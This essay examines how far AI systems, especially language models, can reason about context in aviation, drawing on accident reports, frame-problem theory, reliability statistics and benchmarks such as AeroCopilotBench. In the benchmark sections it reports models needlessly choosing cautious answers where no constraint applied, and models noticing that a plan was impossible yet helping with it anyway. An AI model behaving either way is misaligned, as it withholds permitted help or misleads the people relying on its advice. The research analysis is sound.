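# The limits of AI contextual reasoning in aviation operations

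## What context means in flying, maintaining and directing aircraft

Contextual reasoning means working out which facts of a particular situation bear on a decision and adjusting the decision to fit them. Although aviation relies on written procedures more than most industries do, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers reason this way on every shift, because procedures cover only the facts their writers thought of. Developers now offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems to all three professions, mostly as advisers. The tasks these systems can safely be given depend largely on how much of this reasoning they can do, and how reliably.

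Many airports steer jets towards particular runways to reduce noise for neighbours. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration's list of standard terms, calls this a runway use program. Suppose a controller offers a crew one of these runways at night. It is long enough, and the crew would normally accept it. But the airport has reported snow on the last third (a condition code of 3, on a scale from 1 for poor to 6 for dry), the wind is now behind the aircraft, and one of the brakes is out of use. The controller mentions none of this when offering the runway. Each fact alone might be tolerable, but together they can make the runway too short. The crew should then ask for another, which the glossary explicitly allows.

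A mechanic also needs context to interpret a fault message. On 25 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia captain saw a warning about the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at speed. He called a technician, who cleared the warning by pulling and resetting circuit breakers. The aircraft's history suggested that a reset, the obvious response to the message alone, would not be enough. The magazine *Flying* counts more than 30 such faults in 74 flights that month, and DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) gives the cause as a cracked solder joint. Guidance from the manufacturer, Airbus (2022), warns that inappropriate resets can hide a worsening defect. The right response also depends on where the aircraft is. On 28 December 2014, a captain tried in flight a method that he had seen an engineer use on the ground. The autopilot disengaged, the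 aircraft rolled, the crew lost control and 162 people died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Unresolved Fault*.

A controller can lack context about what a pilot believes. At Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, the tower told a coast guard aircraft, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5". The controller meant that the aircraft was first in the departure order and should stop short of the runway, but the captain took the message as permission to enter it. He was carrying earthquake supplies and supposed that the tower had given him priority. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the controller had checked the flight plan and concluded that a supply flight did not need priority. About two minutes later, a landing airliner hit the coast guard aircraft, killing five of the six people aboard the smaller plane.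 A controller who knew that the captain expected priority would have had good reason to leave out "number one" or mention the arriving airliner.

### What the decisions require

Part of contextual reasoning is common sense, the everyday knowledge of how things and people behave that no procedure spells out. For example, a component that fails again after every reset is probably broken, and a captain on a relief flight may well expect to go first. The rest is professional knowledge, and it helps to distinguish four abilities that a good decision uses together, because a person or a machine can have one without the others.

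Relevant information helps only if it arrives and someone notices it. At Haneda, a warning about the occupied runway appeared on the controller's screen, but the controller and colleagues paid it no attention, according to The Japan News' *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026). The authorities have reportedly added an audible alarm since. Before an airliner struck a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026, the crew of another truck in the same convoy tried to call the tower, but a simultaneous transmission blocked the call, according to the preliminary report of the US accident investigators, the NTSB (2026). A controller cannot reason from a message that did not get through, although a good controller may wonder about a garbled one.

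Knowing a fact is different from knowing what it implies. Before the coast guard aircraft left its stand, its auxiliary power unit (a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground) stopped each time the crew connected its generator. The mechanics decided that a control unit was faulty, and one of them fetched a replacement. Then they began to doubt the diagnosis because they had not done enough troubleshooting to support it. Word came that the destination could lend a power vehicle, and the captain agreed to use that to start the engines there. This fact about equipment at another airport changed the sensible course of action, although the mechanics never established why the auxiliary power unit kept stopping.

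Context also includes which rule applies to a particular aircraft in a particular place. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) says that manufacturers' procedures "may be generic in their applicability". Airlines adapt them to their own fleets and routes. Separation, the minimum distance or height that controllers must keep between aircraft, also varies. Between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum is 1,000 feet for aircraft approved for that spacing and 2,000 feet for others. Someone who remembers only the first number will give the wrong answer for an aircraft without that approval.

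The hardest of the four may be recognising that no rule fits. The FAA's guidance asks airlines for procedures covering any "reasonably anticipated" abnormal situation or emergency. That is as much as anyone could ask, but it necessarily leaves some situations uncovered, and to the people facing them, these often look like the nearest listed case. By law, the pilot in command has final authority over the flight and may depart from a controller's clearance in an emergency. But a pilot who recognises that no rule fits still has to work out what to do next. The AirAsia captain had tried the normal procedure and seen it fail to stop the faults, and then chose something worse.

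### Who does what

Airliners carry two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Either may be the captain. Controllers issue the clearances and instructions that keep aircraft apart in the air and on the runways. Traffic managers at the FAA's national command centre watch the flow of traffic across the country and reroute or delay flights when weather or demand would overload part of the system. The airline's dispatcher plans the route and fuel and, in US airline service, shares responsibility with the captain for releasing the flight. Licensed mechanics diagnose and repair faults, and one of them signs to return the aircraft to service.

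These people check one another, but the checks have limits. The best known is the readback, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can check it. It works against mishearing if the controller listens. In another runway incident, the Japan Transport Safety Board thought it somewhat likely that a wrong readback had gone unnoticed because it was unclear, came over a loudspeaker, and reached a controller who assumed it was correct. A readback is much less effective against misunderstanding. The coast guard crew at Haneda read their instruction back and then acted on a different one. It offers no protection when the instruction itself is wrong. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, the controller at LaGuardia cleared the fire truck to cross while the jet was about 130 feet above the ground and a quarter of a mile out, and the truck's crew read the clearance back. Someone comparing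 the clearance with the jet's position might have caught the mistake.

### Conventional automation, machine learning and language models

People use "AI" for quite different kinds of software, and evidence about one kind often does not transfer to another.

Conventional automation, such as an autopilot, is software that follows rules written by engineers. Another example is the safety logic in airport surface radar, which projects the paths of aircraft and vehicles on the runways and sounds an alarm when it predicts a collision. LaGuardia had such a system, but it gave no alarm. The seven emergency vehicles had no transponders (radio devices that report identity and position), so the system could not tell all of them apart and therefore could not match the truck's path against the airliner's. These systems can also sound alarms about situations that are not considered unsafe, including approved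 operations. The FAA calls these "nuisance alerts". In both cases, the system used only the facts that engineers had chosen in advance.

In machine learning, developers derive a program's behaviour from data instead of writing it rule by rule. Most machine learning systems in aviation research are narrow, taking one kind of input and producing one kind of output. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews many classifiers that estimate a pilot's workload or fatigue from brain signals, heartbeat or eye movements. Such a classifier can be very accurate without helping to decide whether the pilot should divert.

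A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system, trained on text, that answers questions, writes and can operate software tools. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a flight simulator as a cockpit adviser. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the model receives the flight data and offers advice. In one scenario it interpreted a fuel imbalance as a possible leak and ranked the airports to which the aircraft could divert. The categories overlap, because a general model can be put to a narrow use. One group in the review by Yiu and colleagues trained an LLM further on gaze data to detect workload, with 87.3% accuracy.

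The LaGuardia alarm's failure to sound is evidence about fixed rules and missing transponders, not about LLMs. A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to that classifier and to people like those in its data. Findings about how pilots supervise an autopilot are mainly about pilots, and may apply to pilots using an LLM adviser to the extent that their role is similar. A test result for an LLM applies to one model with the documents and tools it had during the test. By December 2026, models stronger than most of those researchers have tested in aviation were publicly available, so an older failure shows that the failure was possible then, but not whether a current model would repeat it.

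### How an LLM arrives at an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. In training, developers adjust the numbers used in this computation until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then adjust them further so that it produces more answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many recent models also write out intermediate working, which helps with multi-step problems. The trained numbers encode a great deal of knowledge, including much common sense about causes and effects, but the process doesn't require the model to look up a fact before stating it.

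A model by itself also has no access to tonight's weather or one airline's manuals, so developers add them to the text it reads. LeRAAT does this by retrieval. Its software converts the aircraft's manuals to plain text, cuts the text into short overlapping passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the pilot's situation into numbers in the same way, finds the ten passages with the closest numbers, and sends them to the model along with the flight data, warning messages, and nearby runways and weather. Developers can also give the model tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example for the landing distance at a given weight, and ordinary software calculates the answer and adds it to the text.

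All of this reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The best-known error is hallucination, in which a model fluently states something that is false or has no basis in its sources. Schlichting and colleagues add that hallucinations are hard to identify without a separate way to verify them, and a pilot in an emergency has little time for that. Retrieval can also miss the passage that matters, such as a footnote on braking in the performance tables, because it looks for passages that resemble the question.

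An AI adviser can also be wrong without stating anything false. The three professional pilots who tried LeRAAT asked its developers to give the model more information on runway directions and on notices to pilots, the bulletins that announce closed runways and broken equipment. Without those notices, an adviser could recommend an airport whose runway had closed that morning, even if its reasoning agreed with every document it had. Checking the answer against the manual would not catch this error, and neither would tests that look only for false statements. For contextual reasoning, this kind of failure is probably more important than a false statement.

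### What each kind of evidence can show

There has been much research, but most of it addresses other questions. In a review that excluded maintenance, Yiu and colleagues found 175 studies that applied AI to aviation safety. Of these, 54 dealt with accidents and incidents, mainly by analysing reports, and 59 assessed the mental state or performance of pilots and controllers. The other 62, about a third, covered systems meant to help run an operation, such as conflict resolution or virtual copilots. LLMs came late, with a first paper in 2022 and 28% of the studies published in 2024.

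Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none is sufficient alone. Theory can give reasons to expect failures in situations that nobody listed, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they will happen. Written tests are cheap, repeatable and broad, but the question writer has usually already picked out the relevant fact and put it on the page, often with little else around it. The AI system then only has to know what the fact implies and which rule applies. Interactive tests, in which the system must act while traffic moves, require it to notice some of the relevant facts itself, but only within the world the simulator's designers built.

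Simulator trials with people test the human and the machine together, as most of these systems would be used in practice. A good advisory system can cause harm if pilots follow it without checking other evidence (automation bias). Operators may also not expect what the software does, even when it is behaving correctly (automation surprise). These trials tend to be small, and the participants know they are in a simulator.

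Accident investigations record details of real situations that the tests lack, such as who was listening on a loudspeaker. They are the best record of which unstated facts turn out to matter. However, most concern people and conventional automation, and they overrepresent failures because flights on which somebody noticed the problem in time rarely get a report. Evidence from systems in service is biased towards success, because operators tend to begin with the tasks they think safest and keep people nearby to catch mistakes. Regulators' documents set out what a developer must demonstrate, including the conditions in which an AI component is meant to work (its operational design domain) and the rigour that its development demands (its assurance level), but they do not show that any existing system can meet those requirements.

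## Theoretical reasons to expect failures in unlisted situations

Two arguments suggest that AI systems will sometimes fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that testing may not reveal this beforehand. The first is that nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might affect a decision. The second, a statistical argument, is that nobody can test a system for long enough to show that its dangerous failures are as rare as aviation requires. Both arguments are decades older than LLMs, which have considerably weakened the first but hardly affected the second.

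### Circumstances that nobody can list

In the 1960s some AI researchers tried to build programs that would plan by deduction from statements about the world. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes and, less obviously, what it leaves unchanged. When a mechanic opens a panel, the fuel in the tanks stays where it is, but the program can't deduce this unless a programmer has written it down. With 50 possible actions and 200 changeable facts, the programmer might have to write 10,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

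In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the name "frame problem" to the broader question of how a reasoner with limited time finds the few facts that matter. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon, and although the robot has that fact in memory, it doesn't deduce that the bomb will come along. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It deduces that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The last robot can mark implications as irrelevant, but its bomb explodes while it is still marking thousands of them.

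Checking every fact for relevance takes too long, so a system needs a way to choose which facts to check. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how any non-magical system can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance. This is almost the same as asking how contextual reasoning is possible.

The qualification problem is that a rule can have more exceptions than anyone can list. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of the rule that a rowboat can get people across a river. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Even after so many conditions have been added that the rule is almost impossible to apply, someone can still think of another. "This runway is long enough for this jet" is the same kind of rule. It holds unless there is snow, a tailwind, a brake out of use,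 or a condition that the performance tables don't cover.

McCarthy's remedy was to let the program assume that nothing prevents the crossing unless the known facts imply an obstacle. This makes planning possible, but the result is a conjecture that new information can overturn. He also pointed out that a puzzle, by convention, contains only what its text mentions or implies, so a solver who proposes walking to a bridge upstream is cheating, whereas someone at a real river ought to look for the bridge. Most written tests of AI systems are puzzles in this sense, but a flight can involve obstacles and options that the system's input doesn't mention.

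This argument shows that a longer rulebook won't be enough, but it doesn't prove that machines must fail. Dennett called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", because people face it too and usually cope, in ways they can't discover by introspection. McCarthy thought that both people and programs must jump to conclusions to succeed.

### Learned systems in unfamiliar conditions

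Developers who use machine learning don't have to write a list of rules, but they depend on their training examples instead. When an input is unlike those examples, the output depends on how the learned patterns happen to extend to it. The program still produces an answer, usually in the same form as its good ones. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between the conditions in training and those in service.

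If developers train a program to estimate braking conditions from camera images at airports that clear snow quickly, its training data may not include wet snow over ice. The program's estimates can also be wrong when every image looks familiar. If an airport changes its de-icing chemical, for example, a surface with the same appearance may give different braking. Snow, a tailwind and a failed brake may also each be common in the training data but rarely occur together.

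Engineers add safety margins to physical structures to protect them against unforeseen conditions. A bridge that can carry twice the expected load will probably survive a somewhat unusual one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this rarely works for software. A small change in input can produce a completely different output, and failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, so there is often no single stress to add a margin for.

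Aviation authorities regard these as open problems. A two-year project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published its final report in 2024, examined whether training data represent service conditions, whether developers can guarantee performance on new data, and how robust the models are. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still called for better ways to manage the uncertainties in such models.

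### How far everyday knowledge helps

LLMs offer the best reply to these arguments. Their training text describes oars, leaky boats, icy runways and exhausted captains, so few individual facts are new to them, and they can respond sensibly to many cases that no programmer considered.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) provides some direct evidence. It gave 13 models ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, delayed trains, flowers in bloom and a building that might collapse. Each model had to say which facts affected the route to a library, then replan after a path closed and the traveller added a train journey. Several of the closed commercial models, a group that included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high over five attempts and did not get stuck as Dennett's robots did. But the test was small and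 scored on scales that Oka designed. It also gave the models all the facts, so they only had to sort them, which is easier than noticing that one is missing.

A system can have a great deal of information and still fail to detect when its usual answer stops applying. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, although they presumably had the information that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

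*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions of this kind, in which numbers and procedural details distract from the fact that the plan cannot work. One involves refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. In July 2026 the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. Models failed more often when the question contained more numbers. Because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made models fail, these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Some responses mentioned the problem and then helped with the impossible plan anyway. When the researchers asked four of the models about the underlying fact directly, without the distracting task, the models answered correctly in more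 than 90% of those cases, which shows that they had the knowledge but had not acted on it.

Wu and colleagues also found that an instruction to check feasibility first helped considerably. But every one of their questions contains a trap, so a model that becomes more cautious in general will score better. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing scenarios in pairs. One version contains a hidden constraint, and the other removes it with a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. A model that understands the constraint should change its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, but chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where it did not. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real constraint. Only one of twelve comparisons between prompts showed that a prompt helped models tell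 the two versions apart.

On this paired measure, the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.876, slightly above the human raters' 0.867, and the other nine scored between 0.410 and 0.843. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept. The top model's score is evidence against any claim that LLMs are inherently unable to do this, and stronger models have appeared since.

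A separate experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how the weaker models go wrong. It varied the distance to the car wash for seven models with downloadable weights. Each model's preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve whether or not the car had to be there. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving, and six of the seven models still preferred walking at short distances. These models treated a decisive fact as one consideration among others. A cockpit adviser that did the same with a closed runway might still recommend the airport if it were close enough. A test consisting only of emergencies in which diverting is correct would reveal little, because an adviser that always recommended diverting would get full marks.

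### What failure-free testing can prove

If lists and broad knowledge both leave gaps, developers might try to show by long testing that the gaps rarely matter. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability of getting through n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high rate. The conventional 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

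e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, in other words, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three per thousand hours.

| Failure-free hours | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed by one copy running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| 30 million | 1 per 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
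| 3 billion | 1 per billion hours | 342,000 years |

The last row matters because regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to be about that rare. A calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini supports such a strict target. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

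*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take ten billion hours on average, which is more than a million years for one copy of the software, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing faults as they are found does not make testing sufficient to establish very high reliability, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They also note that, for someone who starts with no opinion about a system, t hours without failure justify only an even bet that it will run for another t hours without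 failure. Anyone who is confident that a system will run for a million hours after testing it for a thousand must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

### When the test is unlike the service

The 3/n limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

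An LLM experiment with the car-wash question shows how badly the limit can mislead. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes 100 trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to reason in a set structure, answered correctly every time. By the formula, its failure rate should be below about 3%. The experimenters then placed the same instructions inside a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products. The model failed all 20 trials with one version of the longer prompt and 14 of 20 with another. The 3% limit was calculated correctly, but for a system that no customer would have used.

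For an aviation adviser, the conditions include the instructions, the retrieved documents, the weather and how pilots phrase things under stress. A million uneventful hours in cruise would reveal little about how the adviser performs on a night when the runway is icy and a brake has failed. The two arguments are connected, because a tester who cannot list the relevant circumstances cannot make sure the test includes them in the right proportions. The hours may also be less independent than they look if they repeat similar flights. Every change to the model or its instructions also weakens the earlier evidence, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

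Simulation makes it practical to run enormous numbers of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but say that doubts about the test equipment and about whatever decides which answers are correct then limit what the trials can show. The second doubt is serious with LLMs. When Li and colleagues told an automatic judge what the hidden constraint was, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong in the scenarios where they had removed that constraint.

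### When copies fail together

Aircraft designers often get high reliability from several less reliable parts. For example, they can have three computers vote, which protects against a broken circuit in one computer but not against a mistake in a program all three share. Suppose each computer has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong output. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. If all three run the same flawed program on the same input, that chance is still one in a million.

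Separately written programs help less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different people had written the versions to meet the same requirements, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are hard, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

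Different LLMs seem to behave similarly. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker open-weight models failed on largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most distinctive set of failures. A second opinion from a different model may therefore be useful, but multiplying the two error rates would probably understate the chance that both models are wrong. Asking the same model again is less useful. Its answers can vary from run to run, so repetition may catch an occasional error, but probably not a consistent misunderstanding.

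Two pilots are not independent either, because they share training and instruments, and a confident captain can persuade a colleague of something false. But they have different experience, and one pilot's misreading of a new notice usually affects one flight. If a widely used model misreads it, every crew that asks may get the same wrong advice on the same night, and a dispatcher who consults that model will seem to confirm the error. Once somebody finds the fault, though, one correction can reach every copy of the model.

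### Conventional software and human crews

Conventional software has not met the billion-hour standard by testing either. Littlewood and Strigini quote industry guidance that set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method could justify confidence in the results. Certification relied instead on disciplined development, which Littlewood and Strigini considered inadequate. Still, it would be inconsistent to reject an LLM solely because testing cannot prove that it meets the standard, since testing has never proved this for an autopilot.

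Engineers have other grounds for trusting an autopilot, though. They can keep the program simple, connect each rule to a requirement, change little between versions and sometimes prove that a design has a particular property. An LLM's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings learned in training, few of which correspond to a checkable requirement. The comparison with autopilots therefore doesn't remove the need for evidence about LLMs, and much of the usual evidence is unavailable for them.

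A better approach is to design the system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that capped the reliability claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands and relied on separate safeguards for the rest. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and testing that many is feasible. One option in aviation is run-time assurance, in which a simpler and more trusted program monitors the AI system and takes over if the AI's output breaks a limit. This works well for limits that engineers can state, such as a minimum height, but helps less with bad advice that breaks no stated limit.

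Human crews make errors far more often than once per billion hours, but most are harmless because somebody catches them or the circumstances leave room for error, whereas the target concerns catastrophic failures. For an adviser, the practical question is whether crews do better with it than without it, which takes far less testing to answer. If unaided crews mishandled a difficult scenario one time in five, about 200 runs with the adviser and 200 without would probably be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But such a trial could not rule out rare disasters caused by the adviser. Even if none occurred in the 200 runs with it, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate would be 1.5% per run.

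## Tests of aviation knowledge and of emergency procedures

The easiest way to test an LLM's knowledge of aviation is with a written exam, and by mid-2026 the best models did fairly well on these. Models did worse when researchers had them handle an engine fire in a simulated cockpit, and those with nearly equal exam scores performed very differently from one another.

### Multiple-choice questions

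*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested LLMs on 300 multiple-choice questions about running flights and airports. Of these, 152 concern safe work around parked and taxiing aircraft, 85 concern the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), 51 concern US federal regulations, eight are trivia, and only four are complex scenarios. The models answer without access to any documents. The benchmark deliberately excludes safety-critical functions, and a separate benchmark, CAMB, covers maintenance.

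On 29 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score of 44 entries, at 82.7%. GPT-5 followed with 80.3%, then Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.0% each. Each model took the test once, and a score on 300 questions has a standard error of just over two percentage points, so a different set of questions could easily reorder the leaders. The top score had been about 75% in early 2025. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 64.0%. Brooker and Hughes can't rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data, since the questions and the manuals behind them are public.

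They compare these scores with a figure of about 95% for human experts, but that figure comes from a quiz at a conference stand, where a few volunteers answered some of the questions. Official exam results vary with the exam and who takes it, and they suggest that 95% may be a high standard for a model. According to the FAA's *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests*, candidates for the airline transport certificate on multi-engine aeroplanes averaged 94.8%, while candidates for a private pilot certificate averaged 81.6% and aspiring dispatchers 80.6%. These are different exams, and people study for them, so the averages don't show that GPT-5.5 knows as much as a new dispatcher.

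The models had the most trouble with US regulations. The 31 models that Brooker and Hughes scored on the current version of the test had an average error rate of 53.0% on those questions, compared with 23.5% on ICAO standards and 22.7% on ground operations. Part of the gap comes from flaws in the test. Among the questions that models missed most, Brooker and Hughes found two where the answer key was wrong and nearly all the models were right, and a few more that look doubtful. Another four depend on a diagram that the models never received. The true error rate on US regulations is therefore probably lower, although it is hard to say by how much.

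One of the genuine errors concerns traffic cones. A ground operations manual requires a cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft, and leaves the cones at the wingtips to industry recommendations or the airline's own rules. When asked which cone is mandatory, nearly every model chose the wingtips. That answer reflects common practice at airports but misses this manual's specific rule.

Brooker and Hughes classify 60% of their questions as requiring some reasoning, such as comparing options or thinking through a scenario. Models got 30.1% of these wrong, compared with 25.9% of the questions that require only recall. The small difference doesn't mean the models reason nearly as well as they remember, because a multiple-choice question supplies most of the relevant facts and includes the correct answer. In a separate informal exercise, the researchers asked models to schedule snow clearing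 on aircraft stands. Crews could clear only one stand at a time, and only between one aircraft's departure and the next one's arrival. Some of the schedules broke these limits.

### Pilots, lay people and a small model

Even a perfect exam score wouldn't show that a model makes the choices a pilot would. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues asked 36 professional pilots, 36 people who had never flown an aircraft, and one LLM the same six hypothetical questions. The LLM was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024 that they had trained further on aviation texts and accident reports.

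Two of the questions were abstract gambles with lives, of the kind psychologists use to study prospect theory. According to this theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, even when the two choices differ only in wording. Three questions described operational hazards, and one was an ethical dilemma about a rescue.

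| Risky option | Pilots who chose it | Lay people who chose it | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Chose it |
| Proceed despite a risk of serious failure | 0% | 31% | Chose it |
| Keep to a route through a storm | 0% | 47% | Chose it |
| Go back for 30 more people, with a 50% chance of losing everyone | 0% | 18% | Chose it |
| Gamble instead of accepting certain deaths | 100% | 65% | Chose it |
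| Gamble instead of saving a certain number | 43% | 47% | Declined |

On the two abstract gambles, the model switched in the same direction as the people. On the three operational questions, the model took the risk every time and no pilot did. In the rescue question, 20 people are already safe. Going back for another 30 gives an average of 25 survivors if "everyone" means all 50, slightly more than the certain 20, yet every pilot and most of the lay people chose to bring the 20 home. De Morais and colleagues interpret this choice as a duty of care towards the people already rescued, and the model's choice as an attempt to maximise the number of survivors. They conclude that a model can copy human biases in abstract problems and still lack the judgement aviation requires, which is grounded in context and bound by duty.

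One model is enough to establish part of that conclusion. If a single system resembles people on gambles but differs from pilots on every operational question, then resembling people on gambles doesn't guarantee pilot-like judgement. But one small model can't show how LLMs in general behave, and the study is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

De Morais and colleagues report that the pilots and the model differed significantly on the operational questions, with p-values below 0.005, but no standard test can produce a p-value below about 0.027 from a single answer. When one respondent out of 37 disagrees with the rest, the probability that it happens to be the model is 1 in 37, or about 0.027.

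The "maximising" explanation also fits the answers poorly. It explains the rescue answer, but switching off the weather radar has no obvious benefit. A simple preference for the bolder option would explain five of the six answers. The pilots were describing in a questionnaire what they would do, and the approved answer to a question about flying through a storm is easy to guess.

### A cockpit the model has to operate

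AeroCopilotBench, a benchmark released in August 2026, tests what models do in 73 tasks based on emergency and abnormal procedures. The procedures come from the operating handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They include engine failures and fires, electrical faults, landing gear that won't come down and a propeller that spins too fast. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, while an imaginary captain flies. Twelve models attempted each task three times, making 2,628 runs.

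The model starts with a short instruction and must use commands to get any other information. One command lists the aircraft's controls and instruments, another reads a single one of them, a third moves a control, and a fourth marks the task as finished. Eight more look up information such as weather, runway details and regulations, much of which is irrelevant to the emergency. Every task comes with the same twelve commands, so the selection gives no clue about the emergency. No command shows the whole instrument panel at once, so the model must choose which instruments to read.

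Some facts are hidden from the model altogether. In one Cessna task, the engine has stopped in flight. The airspeed is 62 knots, and the engine speed and oil pressure are both zero. From these readings, the model should infer that the propeller has stopped rather than being turned by the airflow. The developers have also left the fuel selector on one tank and the ignition on one of its two circuits, without mentioning either. The model has to find and correct these settings, check the fuel pump and mixture, and reach a suitable speed (the handbook's is 68 knots). When all the conditions hold, the software changes a hidden variable from "engine stopped" to "engine running". The model can't read that variable, so it has to detect that engine speed and oil pressure have recovered, and then turn off the auxiliary fuel pump before finishing.

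Each task has a list of goals for the final state of the aircraft, some of them critical, such as an engine that runs again. It also has hard safety constraints, 259 of them across the 73 tasks, that apply throughout the run. In the restart task, for example, the model mustn't cut the electrical power before the engine is going. The software records any violation when it happens, doesn't tell the model, and doesn't remove it from the record if the model later puts the switch back. The score for a run is then

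success = 1 if all goals are met at the end and no constraint was ever broken; otherwise 0

A model's success rate is the fraction of its three runs of each task that succeed, averaged over the 73 tasks. The developers also calculate a partial score, which is the fraction of goals the model met, or zero if it missed a critical goal or broke a constraint.

### How often the models succeeded

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a success rate of 72.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 59.4% and Qwen3.7-Max 58.9%. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.1, reached 53.0%, and the weakest of the twelve models scored 12.3%. None of the 73 tasks had a 100% success rate over its 36 runs, and 31 had an average success rate of 25% or less.

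Across all the models, 66.6% of failed runs achieved the critical goals but left others undone, so a failure here is usually milder than a crash. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety constraint in only 2.7% of its runs, about six out of 219, and its average partial score was 0.91. The success rate counts all unfinished items the same, although some matter more than others. A fuel pump left on after a successful restart is a minor lapse, whereas a power source left on during an electrical fire can keep the fire burning.

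Models with similar success rates can also differ in safety. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max are less than a percentage point apart on success, but Gemini broke a constraint in 0.5% of runs (one run) and Qwen in 9.6% (about 21). When choosing a cockpit adviser, the rate of broken constraints probably matters more than the success rate.

### Whether a success can be repeated

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks, or 39 out of 73. Suppose that every run had the same 72.6% chance of success, whatever the task and whatever happened in the other runs. The chance of three successes in a row would be

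0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 ≈ 0.38

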